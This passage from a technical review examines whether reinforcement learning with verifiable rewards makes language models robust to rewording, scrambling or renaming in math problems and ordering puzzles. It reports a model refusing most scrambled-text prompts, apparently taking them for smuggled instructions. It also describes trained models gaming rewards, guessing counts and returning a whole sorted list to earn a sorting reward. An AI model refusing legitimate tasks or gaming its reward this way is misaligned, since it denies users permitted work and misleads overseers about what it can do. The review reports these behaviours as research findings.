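If training makes a model box its answers more often, its robustness to presentation can appear to improve when it hasn't. A hypothetical model solves every problem correctly in both of two wordings, and boxes its answer 34.7% of the time before training and 81.9% afterwards, independently for each wording. These are Lyu's rates for responses that finished within the limit. An extractor that accepts only boxed answers would find both answers in 12% of pairs before training and 67% afterwards, and exactly one in 45% before and 30% afterwards. Measured invariance, the share of pairs in which both wordings are scored the same, would rise from 55% to 70%, although true invariance was 100% throughout. A study of reworded problems that uses a strict extractor could report this as a gain in robustness. It could also report a false loss if training taught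 the model to box its answers under one familiar template but not under others.

Correcting the extractor would remove this error but would not show whether RLVR makes models robust. Lyu's two prompts use the same question wording and differ only in whether they ask for a box. The main results of Shao, Xin, Wu and their colleagues also use the benchmarks' own wording. A gain of 9.6 points on that wording is compatible with robustness, triggers or parallel gain.

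An observation in *Spurious Rewards* suggests that a model's habit of using code may depend on how a problem is presented. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar benchmark problems, but it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. Since its answers with code were right about twice as often as its answers without, the retelling may have lowered its accuracy substantially. RLVR then raised the frequency of code on the original wording from 65% to over 90%. The retold examples come from before this training, so they cannot show whether RLVR also increased code use on retold problems, as robustness would require, or only on familiar wording, as the trigger hypothesis predicts.

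## Released models on rewritten competition problems

The most direct way to test sensitivity to presentation is to rewrite problems and give them to models that developers have already released. This requires no new training, so testers can study larger and newer models than most academic groups can afford to train. But a released model has usually gone through several stages of training, and a tester who has only the finished model can measure its sensitivity but can't tell which stage caused it.

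### A hundred problems in twelve versions

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, gave 100 competition problems to 15 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three families: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Sixty of the problems come from AIME 2025 and 2026, and forty from AMC 2023, an easier competition. Each problem has twelve versions: the original English, three paraphrases, three versions with the numbers rearranged, and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Urdu and Swahili. Each checkpoint made 48 attempts at the original and 16 at each of the other versions, for a total of 224 per problem. Rearranging the numbers changes the answer, so those versions are new problems that need the same reasoning. The paraphrases keep both the numbers and the answer, so they are the best test of presentation here.

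One of the measures is again pass@K. If a model gets n of N attempts at a problem right, its estimated chance of at least one success in K attempts is

pass@K = 1 − C(N − n, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of K attempts that contain no correct one. With 3 correct attempts out of 48, pass@1 is 6% and pass@16 is 71%. Li and colleagues put the attempts at all versions of a problem into one pool, so pass@224 is the share of problems that a model solved at least once in any version.

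On the AIME problems, pass@224 was 47% for the Qwen3-4B base model and 90% for the released one. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, it was 15% for the base model, 45% after supervised tuning by Li and colleagues, and 37% for the model that DeepSeek released after GRPO. These figures don't measure robustness, because they count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded in any presentation. A model that solved a problem once in Spanish and never in English gets full credit for it. With two presentations, the pooled measure would count R + U, whereas robust correctness counts only R.

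For robustness, Li and colleagues look at the three paraphrases separately and count a paraphrase as solved if at least one of its 16 attempts is correct. *Any-1* is the share of problems with at least one solved paraphrase, *all-3* is the share with three, and

fragile = (any-1 − all-3) / any-1.

The DeepSeek-Math base model solved at least one paraphrase of 22% of the problems and all three paraphrases of 5%. Its fragile rate is therefore (22 − 5)/22 = 77%.

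| Model | Stage | any-1 | all-3 | Fragile | Minimum fragile rate with identical wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 53% | 26% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised tuning | 75% | 58% | 23% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | Released model | 89% | 84% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 55% | 33% | 40% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised tuning | 81% | 65% | 20% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Released model | 90% | 87% | 3% | 2% |
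| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Base | 22% | 5% | 77% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Supervised tuning | 46% | 21% | 54% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Released model (GRPO) | 45% | 20% | 56% | 44% |

We calculated the last column because some problems would look fragile even if the wording never changed. A model that rarely solves a problem will, by chance, fail all 16 attempts in some batches. As a control, Li and colleagues split the 48 attempts at the original wording into three batches of 16 and treated each batch as if it were a paraphrase. Their pass@K figures set a minimum for the fragile rate in this control.

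On the original wording, the DeepSeek-Math base model solves 12% of problems in an average batch of 16 attempts, and 22% at least once across all 48 attempts. Per 100 problems, the three batches produce about 36 successes, spread over 22 problems. Each of those problems accounts for at least one success, which leaves 14. A problem solved in every batch accounts for two of the 14, so there can be at most seven such problems, and the fragile rate is at least (22 − 7)/22 = 68%. For the GRPO model, the same calculation gives at least 44%, compared with 56% on paraphrases. Rounding in the published rates could move these minimums by a few points, but most of what looks like sensitivity to wording in the DeepSeek models is ordinary inconsistency between attempts.

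Like disagreement between two presentations, the fragile rate falls as accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves every problem in 5% of attempts, whatever the wording. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts is 56%, and its fragile rate is 81%. If it succeeds in 20% of attempts, its fragile rate is 8%. On the original wording, the released Qwen3 models solve 68% and 70% of problems on a single attempt, while the GRPO model solves 10%. We should therefore expect their fragile rates to differ greatly even if all three were equally insensitive to wording.

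Another comparison in the same data suggests that the paraphrases did little harm. Each model made 48 attempts at the original wording of a problem and 48 at its three paraphrases together. The share of problems a model solved at least once never differed by more than five percentage points between the two, and wherever the gap was larger than two points, the share was higher for the paraphrases. If these models depended on the published wording, paraphrasing should have left them unable to solve some problems they could otherwise solve. Paraphrasing could still have a smaller effect on single attempts, which this comparison could miss because a model needs only one success in 48.

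### Why this is not a test of reinforcement learning

In the Qwen3 rows, fragility drops from 51% to 6% and from 40% to 3%, but Qwen's developers trained these two released models by distillation, not reinforcement learning. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one. Here, the small model first imitated the larger model's solutions. Then it wrote its own responses and learned to match the probabilities that the larger model gave to each token. No verifier rewarded its answers, so the drops are not direct evidence that RLVR reduces fragility. Qwen's developers did use reinforcement learning on their flagship models, and some effect of that may have reached the small models through their teachers, but this experiment can't isolate it.

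The released DeepSeek-Math model is the only one of the 15 that had RLVR, and its fragile rate of 56% is close to the 54% of the model that Li and colleagues tuned themselves. They conclude that the RL model improved on single attempts without its solutions becoming more robust to rewording. This holds as a comparison of the two finished models, but it doesn't show whether GRPO raised or lowered the fragile rate, because DeepSeek started GRPO from its own supervised checkpoint, which Li and colleagues did not test. They acknowledge that their comparisons do not isolate any single part of training.

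The translated problems give slightly different results for the same two models. On single attempts in English, the GRPO model beats the supervised one by 2.6 points. It also leads in seven of the eight other languages in an extended set, by 0.6 to 4.3 points, and trails by 0.4 points in Swahili. If the gain were tied to English prompts, it should have mostly disappeared in translation. The figures look more like parallel gain. However, the missing starting point affects them too, and several of the rates are below 5%, where a few lucky attempts matter.

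### Scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changed the text of problems far more drastically. It applied 13 transformations to AIME 2024 and 2025, each a fixed rule that a program can reverse exactly. The table shows six of them applied to one sentence from the notebook problem.

| Transformation | "The pen costs 2 euros." becomes |
|---|---|
| Double negation | The pen costs not not 2 euros. |
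| Wrappers | The 3(pen) costs 2 euros. (A note defines "3(pen)" as "pen".) |
| Word reversal | euros. 2 costs pen The |
| Symbol reversal | ehT nep stsoc 2 .sorue |
| Horizontal snake | First row: "The pen cos". Second row, written right to left: ".sorue 2 st" |
| Vertical snake | Top row: "T p cts eos". Bottom row: "heenos 2ur." (Read down the first column, up the second, and so on.) |

Other transformations swap words for their opposites and supply a key, write the text around the edge of a rectangle, or mix two problems line by line, word by word or letter by letter. Except for the double negations, which need no explanation, each prompt states the rule in plain English and tells the model to recover the original problem before solving it.

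Averaged over the 13 transformations, accuracy dropped by only 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, which Golikov and colleagues attribute to refusals. The model declined most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and they suspect that its safety filters took the scrambled text for an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions. These refusals are a response to the form of the prompt, but the drop does not show how well the model reasons over scrambled text.

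The open-weight models did much worse, with an average drop of 53% for Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. When Golikov and colleagues mixed two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text in a zigzag across several rows, Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved no problems.

### Is decoding part of robustness?

A scrambled problem contains the same mathematics as the original, but the model has to decode the text before solving it, and Golikov and colleagues score only the two steps together. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems in plain text and decodes 20% of the scrambled ones correctly. It will score about 18%, even if its mathematical ability doesn't depend on how a problem is presented. A tester could separate the two steps by checking the decoded text before the answer.

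Two results in the benchmark suggest that decoding matters a great deal. On AIME 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows and 65% when it ran up and down columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%, respectively. The problems are identical once decoded, so the difference must come from decoding or from its effect on solving the problem. One likely reason is that writing a sentence down columns replaces familiar tokens, often whole words, with single letters and odd fragments that rarely occur in training data.

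All eight models did fairly well on problems rewritten with double negations, wrappers or swapped words. These changes leave the text readable and come closest to what we mean by a change of presentation. The largest losses came from transformations that make the text itself hard to decipher. Those losses are a real limitation, but the milder transformations better show whether a model can handle a differently worded textbook exercise.

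Golikov and colleagues interpret their results more boldly. They write that the reasoning of open-weight models is "overfit to standard textual formatting", and they connect this to current reinforcement learning methods. Calling a model overfit means that training on ordinary text made it worse at handling other text, or at least did not make it better. Neither conclusion follows from this experiment, because all eight models are finished reasoning models, with no earlier versions for comparison. The drops would look the same if RLVR had improved performance on scrambled text from a lower starting point.

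The pattern across models doesn't suggest that reinforcement learning caused the failures either. The DeepSeek-R1 distillation learned by imitating written solutions, yet it failed badly on some of the same transformations as Qwen3. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which very probably had a lot of reinforcement learning, held up well.

Golikov and colleagues found another possible cause. They gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt, asked the models to solve them all in order, and scored only the last. Every open-weight model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem as the number of problems before it grew. Although nothing in these prompts needed decoding, a long stretch of the model's own earlier writing was enough to lower its accuracy. Decoding a scrambled problem also produces a long stretch of writing before the model starts on the solution.

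The limit on response length also explains some of the failures. Responses were limited to 32,000 tokens, and the benchmark counts any response that reaches the limit as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle and solved none of the problems, so many of its responses probably reached the limit. But Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 tokens on the vertical snake, where it scored about 1%, so a higher limit would be unlikely to help it much.

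### Ordinary rewording in newer models

Milder tests on more recent models give smaller drops. *Magenta* (2026) reports scores on AIME 2026 before and after DeepSeek-V4-Flash paraphrased every problem. K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and K2-Horizon-7B from 80.0% to 70.0%. The competition has 30 problems, so these drops amount to one and three problems. Without repeated runs on the original wording, we can't distinguish them from sampling variation.

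A model's accuracy can drop little on average but sharply on a particular problem. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts edited problems to mislead a model without changing the answer, for example by exploiting mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. On one problem, such edits cut the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 70% to 20%. Because the experts search for damaging edits, they test something close to the worst case. A model might well do badly on these edits but fine on automatic paraphrases, which test ordinary changes of wording.

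### Renaming and deeper reformulation

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) compares how models handle shallow and deep changes to the same problems. Its dataset, PutnamGAP, contains 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university competition in which most questions ask for a proof. Each problem has five variants, four of which only rename its variables. In a problem about a buoy, the radius r becomes "radius", an unrelated noun such as "monument", a misleading term such as "perimeterlength", or a random string such as "qzxwvtnp". The fifth variant, a *kernel rewrite*, changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. The buoy's two cones become one, and the solver follows the same five steps to reach a different equation.

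Across 18 models, renaming of any kind lowered a model's accuracy by at most 5.6 points, while the kernel rewrites lowered it by up to 15.2 points. OpenAI's o3 scored 51.5% on the original problems, 46.8% with random names and 38.6% on the kernel rewrites.

Hao and colleagues also report a measure that gives much larger figures, the share of originally solved problems that a model fails after they are rewritten. For the median model, it is 40% after renaming and 70% after a kernel rewrite. The 40% may overstate the effect of renaming. Across all models, when the new names were descriptive, such as "radius", models failed 30% of the problems they had solved, yet accuracy barely changed because they also solved problems they had failed before. Each model tried each version only once in the main experiment, so a good part of the 30% would probably appear even if the models were asked the identical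 question twice.

The kernel rewrites put each problem in a new setting, which can make it harder. Hao and colleagues asked a language model to compare the difficulty of each original and its rewrite without telling it which was the original. It judged 487 of the rewrites harder and 537 about equally hard. On those 537, scores fell by 3.4 points on average, compared with at most 2.0 for any kind of renaming. The rewrites still lowered scores more than renaming did, but much of the gap on the full dataset seems to come from their added difficulty. In a smaller test, with fewer than 90 problems per comparison, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 58.8% to 47.1% with random names and from 56.6% to 32.9% on the rewrites. This gives no sign that newer models have become robust to renaming.

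Another of their experiments bears on state robustness because it compares the models' written work as well as their answers. When a model solved a problem but failed its renamed version, its two solutions tended to overlap less than on problems it solved both times, so the new names may sometimes have led it to a different approach. Hao and colleagues then gave four models a second try at such failures. Starting the models with the opening of an expert's solution let them solve more of the renamed problems than a plain retry did, but starting them with the opening of their own earlier solution, with the names changed to match, did not help significantly. The written work is only indirect evidence of a model's internal state.

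A model can also be too insensitive to changes in a problem. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang et al. (2025) altered problems so that the original method no longer worked, and the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini dropped by 16.49%. Huang et al. worry that models apply learned methods without checking whether they still fit. Such a model might pass every paraphrase test, because treating similar-looking problems alike gives the right answer on paraphrases.

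*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tested models on formal proofs. Experts restated 30 theorems so that they looked different but called for the same mathematics, and models tried to prove both versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In one example, the original theorem was that the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle, and the restated theorem was that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. Lean accepts any valid proof, so correct results can't be lost to errors in answer extraction. However, restating a theorem can change the amount of work needed to prove it. In this example, the model has to connect "smallest convex set" with weighted averages, or find a library theorem that does so.

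Most of the 14 systems solved more theorems only in the original version than only in the restated version. The clearest case was Goedel-Prover-V2, which solved six theorems only in the original version and none only in the restated one. Most of the other differences are tiny, and all the systems were tested on the same 30 theorems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

MathAdv includes three stages of one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which brings it closer to a before-and-after comparison than the other tests of released models:

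| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Accuracy on the whole benchmark | Solved only the original | Solved only the restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.25% | 0 | 0 |
| After supervised tuning | 9.06% | 2 | 2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.25% | 4 | 2 |

By these counts, invariance across the 30 theorems is 100% for the base model, 87% after supervised tuning and 80% after reinforcement learning. The base model scores 100% because it proves almost nothing. The drop from 87% to 80% is in the direction that the trigger hypothesis predicts, since the RL model improved only on the original wording, but it is a difference of just two theorems. A different result in a single proof search could have halved it.

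## GRPO runs in which the presentation was controlled

To measure how RLVR changes a model's sensitivity to how a problem is presented, experimenters have to test the model on versions of the problem that differ only in presentation, both before and after training. Puzzles make this practical because a program can generate them, reword them without changing the answer, and grade the responses.

### Who stands in front of whom

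Jiang and Zhai's generator puts *n* people in a random order and writes one sentence for each pair of neighbours. It shuffles the sentences and, separately, a list of the names, then asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends of the line. To make an equivalent presentation, it swaps the names in some of the sentences, replaces the phrase between them with its opposite, and shuffles everything again. Here is a shortened example with four people.

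| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Bob is in front of Cara. Amy is in front of Bob. Cara is in front of Dan. Is Amy in front of Dan? | Dan is behind Cara. Bob is in front of Cara. Bob is behind Amy. Is Amy in front of Dan? |

The correct answer is "yes" both times, and the model is instructed to write nothing else. The puzzles range from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs at each length. Amy appears in only one sentence, and because the question is always about the ends of the line, that sentence is enough to show which end she is at. Longer puzzles therefore mainly give the model more text to search and don't necessarily require deeper reasoning.

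The generator can also express the same order in 31 vocabularies, such as older and younger, earlier and later, or invented words. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on 19 of them, none about positions in a line. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each of the 600 training steps used one puzzle with 16 to 128 people in four presentations (original, partly rewritten, fully rewritten and only reshuffled), with four rollouts per presentation. The model therefore practised on sentences that had been turned round, but not on any that used "in front of" or "behind".

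The table gives results on front/behind puzzles, in percent. The last column shows how often the model gave the same answer when it received the original prompt twice.

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, rewritten | Invariance | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 55.6 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 64.8 |
| After GRPO, seed 42 | 81.2 | 75.1 | 73.3 | 93.7 |
| After GRPO, seed 43 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 67.3 | 89.2 |
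| Qwen3.5-27B, no added training | 81.4 | 72.9 | 72.1 | 78.0 |

The trigger hypothesis fits these results poorly, because accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both presentations in vocabularies the training never used. Across twelve held-out vocabularies, accuracy with seed 42 rose from 61.4% to 87.6% on original puzzles and from 60.2% to 83.7% on rewritten ones, while invariance rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. Seed 43 reached 81.3% invariance. Jiang and Zhai feature seed 42 because it had the higher invariance on these same tests, which biases its figures slightly upward.

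### Why higher invariance is not yet robustness

Before training, the model contradicted itself on 35.2% of repeated prompts and 42.7% of reworded ones, so most of its apparent sensitivity to wording was noise. After training with seed 42, these rates fell to 6.3% and 26.7%, but the gap between them grew from 7.5 points to 20.4. With seed 43, the gap grew to 21.9 points.

A little algebra shows what this difference measures. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability p to one wording of a puzzle and p′ to the other. Its answers to the two wordings differ with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). Two answers to the same wording differ, averaged over the two wordings, with probability p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′). Subtracting gives

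(p − p′)².

The excess disagreement is therefore the squared difference between the model's probabilities of answering "yes" to the two wordings. If it says "yes" 60% of the time to one wording and 40% to the other, the excess is 0.04. If training moves those probabilities to 95% and 5%, the excess rises to 0.81, although the model still favors the same answer to each wording. Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original prompts, so the formula fits their figures only if answers to the rewritten prompts would have been about as repeatable. On that assumption, the typical difference between the two probabilities grew from about 0.27 to 0.45.

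The larger Qwen model has almost the same accuracy and invariance as the 9B model after GRPO, but its repeat agreement is 78.0% instead of 93.7%. Much of its disagreement is noise, which a majority vote over repeated answers could reduce. The trained 9B model's answers vary less between repeats, so voting on a single wording would probably help it less.

Invariance also did not rise by more than we would expect from the gain in accuracy. If successes on the two wordings were independent, the accuracies would imply an invariance of 50.4% before training and 65.7% after training with seed 42. That is a gain of about 15 points, and the measured gain was 16. With seed 43, the expected gain was also about 15 points, but the measured gain was 10. The same calculation on the averages for the twelve vocabularies gives an expected gain of 23.0 points, compared with a measured 23.5. These comparisons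 are rough because they pool short and long puzzles, but they give no evidence that GRPO improved consistency beyond the effect of higher accuracy.

So the robustness hypothesis doesn't fit well either. The model answered correctly under both wordings much more often, with robust correctness on front/behind rising from 33% to about 65%, but the remaining errors depended more on the wording and less on chance. Parallel gain comes closest of the three hypotheses, provided we allow for the effect of accuracy on invariance.

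The averages also hide a failure on long puzzles. With 256 people or more, chance-corrected invariance after GRPO was below zero, meaning the answers to the two presentations agreed less often than unrelated answers with the same overall share of "yes" would. This can happen when one presentation pushes the model towards "yes" and the other towards "no". The training puzzles had at most 128 people, so these puzzles were longer than any in training and also used new vocabulary.

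### What the few updates changed

Only 28 of the 600 training steps updated the model with seed 42, and only 31 did with seed 43. In all the other steps, the four rollouts for each presentation were either all correct or all incorrect, so every advantage was zero.

The model's activations suggest why a small amount of training had such a large effect. On front/behind puzzles with up to 32 people, the untrained model said "yes" more than 90% of the time. Yet Jiang and Zhai trained a linear classifier that could read the correct answer from its activations almost perfectly. The model seems to have had the correct answer available, but a bias toward "yes" overrode it. GRPO greatly strengthened the part of the output that depends on the puzzle. In this respect, the result resembles those with spurious rewards, where training brought out an ability the model already had.

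On long puzzles, the trained model's activations differed between presentations. At 256 people, a linear classifier on those activations scored 0.90 for original puzzles and 0.65 for rewritten ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is evidence against state robustness, but it isn't conclusive. The measurement covers one layer and one position in the text, with 30 pairs of puzzles at each length. The missing information may be elsewhere in the network or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

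### Rewarding agreement

Jiang and Zhai had meant to reward consistency directly. Their reward for a rollout was

r = c + λ · max(0, a − [q² + (1 − q)²]),

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a is the share of answers to the other presentations that match this one, and q is the share of "yes" among all answers to the puzzle. The bracket is the agreement expected by chance, and the bonus weight λ was ½.

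The bonus had no effect because of how GRPO computed advantages. It compared each rollout only with the three others for the same presentation. Within such a group, all the "yes" answers earn one reward and all the "no" answers another, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. If three of the four answers are right, their advantage is +0.58 and the wrong answer's is −1.73, whether the gap is 1 or 1.25. The bonus was too small to reverse the order of the two rewards, so the results above come from rewarding correctness alone.

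Jiang and Zhai then put all sixteen rollouts for a puzzle into one advantage group, stopped dividing by the standard deviation, and let the bonus go below zero. They compared λ = 0 with λ = 0.5.

| Seed | Invariance, λ = 0 | Invariance, λ = 0.5 | Effect of the bonus (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 82.8% | 84.6% | +1.8 (+1.4 to +2.3) |
| 43 | 81.5% | 81.7% | +0.2 (−0.2 to +0.6) |

Changing the seed within one recipe moved invariance by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so the effect of the bonus is no larger than the variation between runs. The intervals don't include that variation, because they reflect only the choice of test puzzles.

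The bonus now changed the direction of most updates, but by only about three degrees on average. When a puzzle has two possible answers and the model usually favours the right one, rewarding agreement with the majority is nearly the same as rewarding correctness. This is a weak test of the general idea, and other agreement rewards may have a larger effect on problems where wrong answers can differ from one another.

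### The comparison with supervised tuning

Supervised tuning transferred much less. Jiang and Zhai tuned the same model on correct answers, in one case using 45,600 examples that covered six vocabularies and showed each puzzle in both presentations. The model reached 100% on the vocabularies it had trained on, but its invariance on front/behind stayed between 56.6% and 58.3% across three variants, including one that also penalized different answers to equivalent puzzles.

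Reinforcement learning can't be credited with the whole difference, because the GRPO runs used 19 vocabularies and the supervised runs used six, and variety in the training prompts can matter a great deal. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) traced much of the poor transfer of supervised tuning on two decision-making tasks to fixed instruction templates. With more varied prompts, the supervised models handled unfamiliar instructions well. Jiang and Zhai also say that their runs don't show which method is better.

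An early version of Jiang and Zhai's generator accidentally created a real trigger by listing the names in the order in which the people stood, which gave away the answer. A model tuned on those puzzles scored at least 99% at every length and in both presentations, but when Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, it scored 62.3% and 66.1%. With the names in order, the model's invariance was 99.9% because both presentations contained the cue. An invariance test can detect reliance on a feature only if the presentations differ in that feature.

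### Models pretrained from scratch

Nobody outside Qwen knows exactly which wordings were in Qwen3.5-9B's pretraining data. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) controlled the pretraining data too. They pretrained transformers with about 45 million parameters, a two-hundredth of the size of Qwen3.5-9B, on 67 million artificial examples. They then tuned the models on 2,000 worked examples and applied GRPO with 1,000 more.

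The main task is to replace each character in a string according to a fixed table, so that EOCNS becomes RGUSP. Ni and colleagues changed the presentation by using a second alphabet with a matching table, in which eocns becomes rgusp. They varied the share of pretraining examples in the second alphabet from none to half, and used only the first alphabet for supervised tuning.

A model that had never seen the second alphabet scored 0% on it before and after GRPO, even when the training problems were in that alphabet. If the model had seen some of the second alphabet in pretraining, GRPO on that alphabet added up to 30 points. GRPO on the first alphabet lowered scores on the second. Replacing a single character with one from the other alphabet made the models do badly both before and after GRPO.

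Two features of the design weaken the evidence that the learned skill is tied to its form. First, the prompt doesn't state that "e" corresponds to "E", so a model that has never seen "e" can't work out its replacement. Understanding a paraphrased problem doesn't depend on an unstated mapping like this. Second, the models already scored 98% in the first alphabet before GRPO, which left almost no new skill to transfer. The losses in the second alphabet are more informative because they show that training on one form can damage performance on another. Ni and colleagues also saw considerable forgetting in a 500-million-parameter model.

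They ran the same kind of experiment on three other changes. The gains below show how many percentage points the share of exactly correct outputs rose after GRPO on the new kind of problem.

| Change | Gain with no exposure in pretraining | Largest gain with exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Second alphabet | 0 | 30 |
| Three steps after practice on one and two | 0 | 39 |
| Seven characters after practice on five and six | 0 | 21 |
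| Two operations combined after practice on each alone | 0 | 10 |

GRPO on two-step problems did improve performance on three-step problems if pretraining had included some three-step problems, but GRPO on one-step problems did not. When Ni and colleagues tested shorter strings instead of longer ones, the models often got every character right but left out one of the padding symbols at the end. The scoring counted these outputs as wrong, so the failure was partly one of answer format, and GRPO did not correct it.

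### What the reweighting theorem allows

Ni and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability Q, and training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the original model, the best attainable probability is

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), with a = e^(1/β).

In other words, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a. The same training could therefore make a model look more or less robust to presentation, depending on its initial accuracy on each version of a problem. If a = 20 and the model initially solves a problem 50% of the time in one wording and 20% in another, its accuracy would rise to 95% and 83%, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 12. If it initially solved the second wording 1% of the time, its accuracy there would reach only 17%, and the gap would grow from 49 points to 78.

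The theorem also gives 0 whenever Q is 0, but it explains little about what happens when Q is small. In the alphabet experiment, β was 0.05, which makes *a* about 485 million, so even a one-in-a-million chance of success could in theory rise above 99%. But a group of eight rollouts would almost never contain a success, which GRPO needs to learn from. This limit comes from sampling, and more rollouts or a little prior exposure can raise the odds of sampling a success.

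Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that a little exposure to a setting in pretraining may be enough for GRPO to succeed in it. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that shared a structure but had different settings, such as a zoo or a school. One setting appeared in pretraining only in its simplest problems. When those problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, GRPO on both settings failed to produce the skill in the rare one. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A change of setting is closer to rewording than a new alphabet is, but GRPO trained on the rare setting too, so the experiment doesn't test a presentation left out of RLVR. The abstract of *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, a study of route-finding, reports a compatible result,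 that data coverage set the limits of what models could do and reinforcement learning made training more stable without extending them.

### Right answers by poor methods

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, asked whether a model that gets more answers right also uses a better method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two problems, each built to have exactly one best solution. In *activity scheduling*, the model gets a table of start and finish times and must choose as many activities as possible without overlaps. The standard method is to sort the activities by finish time and take each one that still fits. In *longest increasing subsequence*, the model must pick the longest rising series from a list of numbers without changing their order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the answer is 335, 452, 606.

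The model outputs both the chosen items and their count, so a correct count with the wrong items indicates that the count was a guess. The table shows scheduling results based on the most common of 256 responses.

| Reward | A rollout earns | Correct count | Correct items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 24% | 0.4% |
| Answer only | 1 for the right count | 68% | 34% |
| Exact items | 1 for the right items in order | 74% | 72% |
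| Prefix | credit for the correct opening part of the list | 75% | 71% |
| Sorting | 1 for sorting all activities correctly | near 0% | near 0% |

Even the answer-only reward improved the chosen items on scheduling, but not on subsequences. There, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave short answers, in which the counts were more often right but the items remained poor. Alam and Rastogi then gave 10% of the reward for keeping the required format. The responses stayed long, and all of them contained Python code, up from 35.1%, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer. Rewarding the items helped more, raising the share of correct series from about 8% to 42%.

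The gap between counts and items is the best evidence for shortcuts. Two other findings are harder to interpret. Alam and Rastogi could predict the trained models' counts from simple features of the numbers, such as how often they rise, with an R² between 0.74 and 0.87, against about zero for the untrained model. But the true count also depends on such features, and several of them were rough methods of solving the problem, so a model that solved it properly would be predictable too. In scheduling, the models that chose the right items about 70% of the time sorted the activities perfectly in only about 2% of responses, so the written sorting step did not produce the schedule. They may have used another method, or sorted only as far as they needed.

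Rewarding the sorting step made things worse. The model learned to return the whole sorted list, including overlaps, as its final answer. After 30 updates with the sorting reward, it no longer improved when Alam and Rastogi switched to rewarding correct counts.

None of this shows sensitivity to wording, because a model that guesses the count from the length of a list could give the same guess however the question is phrased. Alam and Rastogi compared prompts with and without a hint naming the right method and found no significant difference, but a hint also adds information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. Their results are more relevant to state robustness, because they show that a reward for the final answer can raise the score without producing a sound method.

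### From puzzles to mathematics

Unlike in ordinary RLVR on mathematics, the Qwen model had to answer the ordering puzzles immediately, without writing out any reasoning. This difference probably matters more than size. When Jiang and Zhai tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on front/behind puzzles without reasoning, repeat agreement was 90.3% and invariance was 79.2%. At medium reasoning effort, the figures rose to 98.8% and 98.4%. Reasoning may help a model handle differences in wording by letting it first rewrite the sentences in one consistent form. It did not remove the gap on a separate set of puzzles with 2,048 people, where even high effort gave 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the rewritten versions. Still, the 20-point gap after GRPO is not a reliable forecast for models that reason at length.

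The zeros in the from-scratch experiments should be interpreted with similar care. A large model's training data contains most ordinary wordings of a school problem many times over, so a paraphrase is unlikely to resemble an unseen alphabet. Rare notation or a language with little training data might be a closer match.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence from mathematics. It reports that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on mathematics, changed only modestly in accuracy on MATH-500 across five paraphrased system prompts. This suggests some robustness to how general instructions are worded, but the wording of the problems stayed the same, and average accuracy can remain stable even when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Only matched tests on mathematics problems can measure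 how much sensitivity remains after RLVR on mathematics.

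## Persona prompts: a case where robustness rose

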